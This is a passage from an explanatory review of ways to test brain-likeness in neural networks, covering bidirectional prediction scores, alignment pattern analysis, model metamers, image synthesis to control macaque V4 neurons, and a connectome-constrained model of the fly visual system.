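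By this standard, a linear map is not too loose for fMRI. The usual method is still not strict enough because it tests prediction in only one direction. Any animal's brain can be used to predict another's, so Thobani and colleagues require the network and the brain to predict each other.

Topographic networks have an extra training objective that encourages nearby units to respond similarly, as neurons in cortex do. Predicting the brain from the network hardly distinguished them from ordinary networks, but predicting the network from the brain separated the two clearly and favoured topographic networks in which the extra objective had an intermediate weight.

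Thobani and colleagues tested only a few maps, so an untested, stricter one might align animals just as well. They also point out that animals may differ from one another in ways that copies of a network do not.

### Can the brain predict the network?

Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, tested the second direction by fitting readouts that predict the units of object-recognition networks from macaque IT responses. The networks predicted about 50% of the variance in IT, but many of their units could not be predicted from IT. One would expect this pattern if the networks had many features that IT lacks.

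The asymmetry could also arise because experimenters record from only a small fraction of IT's neurons. To check this, Muzellec and Kar predicted each monkey's IT responses from the other's and found no such asymmetry. If the recordings were too sparse to capture IT's main features, they should also have predicted the other monkey's neurons poorly. The check would miss features that neither monkey's electrodes picked up.

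In a related conference abstract, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), Muzellec and Kar used recordings from 288 IT sites in two macaques as they told objects apart in 1,320 pictures. They compared the 10% of a network's units that could be predicted best from IT activity with the 10% that could be predicted worst. The best-predicted units were better at predicting which objects people and macaques would confuse. This held across different kinds of object, which suggests that the units that match IT are more relevant to behaviour.

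According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), Kar thinks networks that fail the reverse test are not good hypotheses about the brain. That is reasonable if the claim is that a whole layer is equivalent to IT. The weaker claim that a layer contains IT's features among others can be true even if the reverse score is low.

A high reverse score can also be misleading. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) trained self-supervised networks without brain data, using an added loss that concentrated a layer's variance in fewer directions. The average variance that IT explained in the layer's units rose from 12% to as much as 29%, while the layer's effective dimensionality fell.

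Units that vary along fewer dimensions are easier to predict. If every unit in a layer responded in proportion to the same feature, and IT also represented that feature, IT would predict the layer perfectly, but the layer would predict very little of IT. Forward scores tend to favour layers with many dimensions and reverse scores tend to favour layers with few, so researchers need both.

Kostousov and colleagues combine the forward score *F* and the reverse score *R* into 2*FR* / (*F* + *R*), which is low if either score is low. The combined score rose from about 20% to 31%. A combined score of 31% and a reverse score of 29% imply that the networks ended up explaining only about 33% of the variance in IT, though Kostousov and colleagues describe the loss in forward prediction as modest.

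### Does the network relate to other brain areas as it should?

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 networks with fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second videos. With a linear readout, the best networks predicted activity in almost every visual area at least as well as another person's brain did.

This doesn't mean that the networks resemble a person's V1 more than another person's V1 does. Suppose that a voxel in each of two people carries the same signal, and half the variance in each recording is noise. The two recordings then correlate at 0.50. A network has no measurement noise, so even if its predictions correlate with the true signal at 0.8, they correlate with a recording at 0.8 × √0.5 = 0.57. Höfling and colleagues also predicted each person from the average of the other nine, which is less noisy, and got a substantially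 higher reference score.

They then introduced a test called alignment pattern analysis, which measures how well a layer matches each of 19 visual areas, not just V1. They do the same with another person's V1 in place of the layer, and correlate the two lists of scores. The table shows an example with four areas and invented scores.

| Area compared | Another person's V1 | Network A | Network B |
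|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| V2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| V4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| MT, which responds to motion | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Correlation with V1's pattern | | 1.00 | −0.39 |

The two networks match V1 equally well, but only Network A matches the other areas to the degree that V1 does. Network B may contain features that help predict many areas, which would make it a useful tool but a poor model of V1 in particular.

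The brain's patterns were very consistent from person to person. In six areas, they also resembled the pattern of physical connections between areas more than chance would predict, with the connections estimated from scans of 1,065 other people. No network reproduced the patterns as well as another person's brain did. The V-JEPA 2 video networks had the highest ordinary scores but did poorly on the patterns for most areas. For most areas, few networks were among the best on both measures.

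Höfling and colleagues used RSA for their main analysis because the linear scores had already reached the person-to-person level. However, fMRI adds blur and noise to both sides of a comparison between people but only to the brain side of a comparison with a network, which could explain part of the difference in patterns.

### Which parts of the response does the network predict?

As mentioned earlier, *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* found that trained and untrained networks with similar scores can predict different parts of the response within a single area. The researchers measured this with "recovery profiles". They found the brain's reproducible dimensions by predicting one half of the repeated recordings from the other half. They then fitted a readout from a network and measured how far the predicted responses cover each dimension:

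coverage = ‖*Q*ᵀ*u*‖²

Here *u* is a unit vector along one of the brain's dimensions, and the columns of *Q* are perpendicular directions that span the predicted responses. Coverage is 1 if the predictions can vary fully along the dimension and 0 if they cannot vary along it. If the dimension lies at 60 degrees to the space of predictions, coverage is cos²(60°) = 0.25.

Predictions from another person's brain covered 0.96 of the most reproducible dimension and a weighted average of 0.87 across the top ten. The researchers then compared 29 pairs of trained and untrained networks. The two networks in each pair had the same architecture and almost the same prediction accuracy. In 23 of these pairs, average coverage differed by more than it did in 90% of similarly matched pairs of human brains. The trained network had the higher coverage in 21 of those 23 pairs.

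Coverage shows only that the predictions can vary along a dimension, not that they are accurate along it. The method also needs repeated recordings, and the study included only early and intermediate visual areas.

### Can people recognise what the network recognises?

The tests so far mostly use ordinary pictures or videos, which may not show where a network and a brain differ. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) instead uses each network to generate the stimuli.

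To recognise a bird, a network has to ignore many differences between pictures, such as the lighting. If it ignores only differences that people also ignore when they recognise objects, people should see a bird in any picture that the network represents in the same way as a photograph of a bird. The researchers tested this in three steps:

1. They ran a photograph through the network and recorded the activations at one layer.
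2. They started with random noise and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations at that layer. The result is called a model metamer.
3. They asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories.

All later layers depend on the matched layer, so the network gives the metamer and the photograph the same classification. A linear readout from that layer would also predict nearly the same brain response to both images.

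People recognized metamers from the late layers of ten object-recognition networks little better than chance, and many of the metamers looked like noise. The same happened with two speech networks when people had to identify a word from 793 options. Networks trained without labels also failed this test. At the time, three of the vision networks ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark for predicting brain responses, so high alignment scores did not rule out this mismatch.

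Metamers that people could not recognise were usually hard for other networks too. This suggests that each network ignores some differences that the task does not require it to ignore, which fits the evidence that a task has many solutions. Some changes to training and architecture made metamers easier for people to recognise, but those from late layers were still much harder to recognise than natural stimuli.

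The metamer test can detect when a network discards details that people notice, but not when it keeps details that people ignore. A network that kept every detail of a photograph would pass, because its metamers would look like the original. The test also uses people's judgments instead of neural recordings, so it cannot show which brain area the network fails to match.

### Can the network control neurons?

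Researchers can also test a network by using it to design pictures that should produce a particular brain response. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) designed pictures to drive chosen sites in macaque V4, then showed them to the monkeys. The pictures pushed activity beyond its natural range, to 39% above the highest response to naturalistic pictures according to the review *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*. Bashivan and colleagues also had some success in controlling the activity of whole populations of sites independently.

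This is a demanding test because the pictures look nothing like ordinary scenes, and a wrong model would probably suggest pictures that don't have the intended effect. But a picture can drive a neuron strongly even if the model is wrong about how strongly. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* (Ren and Bashivan, 2024) examined how accurately models predict V4 recordings that included responses to synthesised pictures. The study fitted readouts from ResNet50 using responses to naturalistic pictures.

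| Test pictures | Sites with a correlation above 0.6 | Sites with a correlation below 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic | 85% | None |
| Synthesised | 38% | 40% |

Ren and Bashivan found that the linear readout was part of the problem. When they fitted it to responses to synthesised pictures, it predicted those responses better but hardly predicted responses to naturalistic ones. The network's features could predict the neurons' responses to either kind of picture, but a readout fitted to one kind did not work well for the other. The gap between the two kinds of picture appeared across different networks, though those trained to resist small adversarial changes often did better. A network's accuracy at recognising objects in unfamiliar kinds of picture did not indicate how well it would predict the neurons' responses.

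Controlling a neuron's response is good evidence that a network and its readout capture what drives the neuron, but it is weaker evidence that task training is responsible, because a network trained on brain data might allow the same control.

Another approach is to choose stimuli for which rival networks predict different responses. A recording cannot favour either network if both predict that a neuron will fire six times, but a single picture can be informative if one predicts two spikes and the other ten. Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) announces a review of this method by Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte, who call such pictures "controversial stimuli". Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons*, similarly exaggerate the features that a network's readout associates with a neuron. They report that this reveals differences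 between networks that are not apparent from scores on natural pictures.

### A network in which every cell has a counterpart

Researchers need a readout for macaque IT because no rule pairs a network's units with neurons. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues avoided the need for one by building a network from the wiring diagram, or connectome, of the fruit fly's visual system (*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, 2024). The network has 45,669 model neurons of 64 known cell types, joined by about 1.5 million connections. Each model neuron corresponds to a real one, so the researchers could compare the responses of the two directly.

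The wiring diagram shows which neurons connect and by how many synapses, and other data showed whether each connection excites or inhibits. The remaining unknowns were the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected cell types, and each type's resting voltage and speed of response. Cells of the same type shared these values, which left only 734 numbers to learn. The researchers set them by training the network to estimate motion in video, without using any recordings of neural activity. A second, small network translated the model's activity into the estimate, but it received only one moment of activity at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself.

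They trained 50 such networks and compared the ten that did the task best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Experiments had established for 32 cell types whether they respond more to light getting brighter or darker. The median prediction was right for all 32, and the best network was right for 30. The networks also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells respond selectively to the direction of motion, while the cells that feed into them do not.

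The researchers then removed the training or parts of the wiring information to see what each contributed.

| Network | Brighter or darker preference | Response to direction of motion |
|---|---|---|
| Full wiring, trained on motion | Accurate | Accurate |
| Full wiring, random values for the unknowns | Accurate | Poor |
| Trained, without the number of synapses | Accurate | Right about which cells are selective, but not about their preferred direction |
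| Trained, with only the connections between cell types known | Poor | Poor |

Preferences for brightening or darkening came mostly from the wiring, while accurate predictions about direction needed both the wiring and the task. This result links particular properties of named cells to the training, which an average score over recording sites cannot do. But the wiring is brain data, so the result does not show that the task alone would produce these cells. Lappalainen and colleagues also chose the task because earlier research had shown that this circuit detects motion.

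The 50 networks had the same wiring and task but reached different solutions. In real flies, a type of T4 cell called T4c prefers upward motion. T4c also preferred upward motion in some of the networks, but it preferred downward motion in others and had no preference in a third group. The group that matched real flies had the lowest average error on the task, but the errors of the other two were only 0.4% and 1.1% higher. Recordings from T4c alone would be enough to identify the correct group, which also made the right predictions about two of T4c's input cells.

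The best-performing networks still mispredicted how Tm4, an important input cell, responds to a flash of light at a single point. The model also leaves out electrical synapses and chemicals that change how neurons respond.

The approach may work less well in densely connected circuits. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this by using wiring and task to try to reconstruct artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. When they knew which units were connected but not how strongly, the typical correlation between the original and reconstructed units was 0.85 if 10% of possible connections existed, but only 0.38 if 80% did. When they also had noisy estimates of connection strength, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density.
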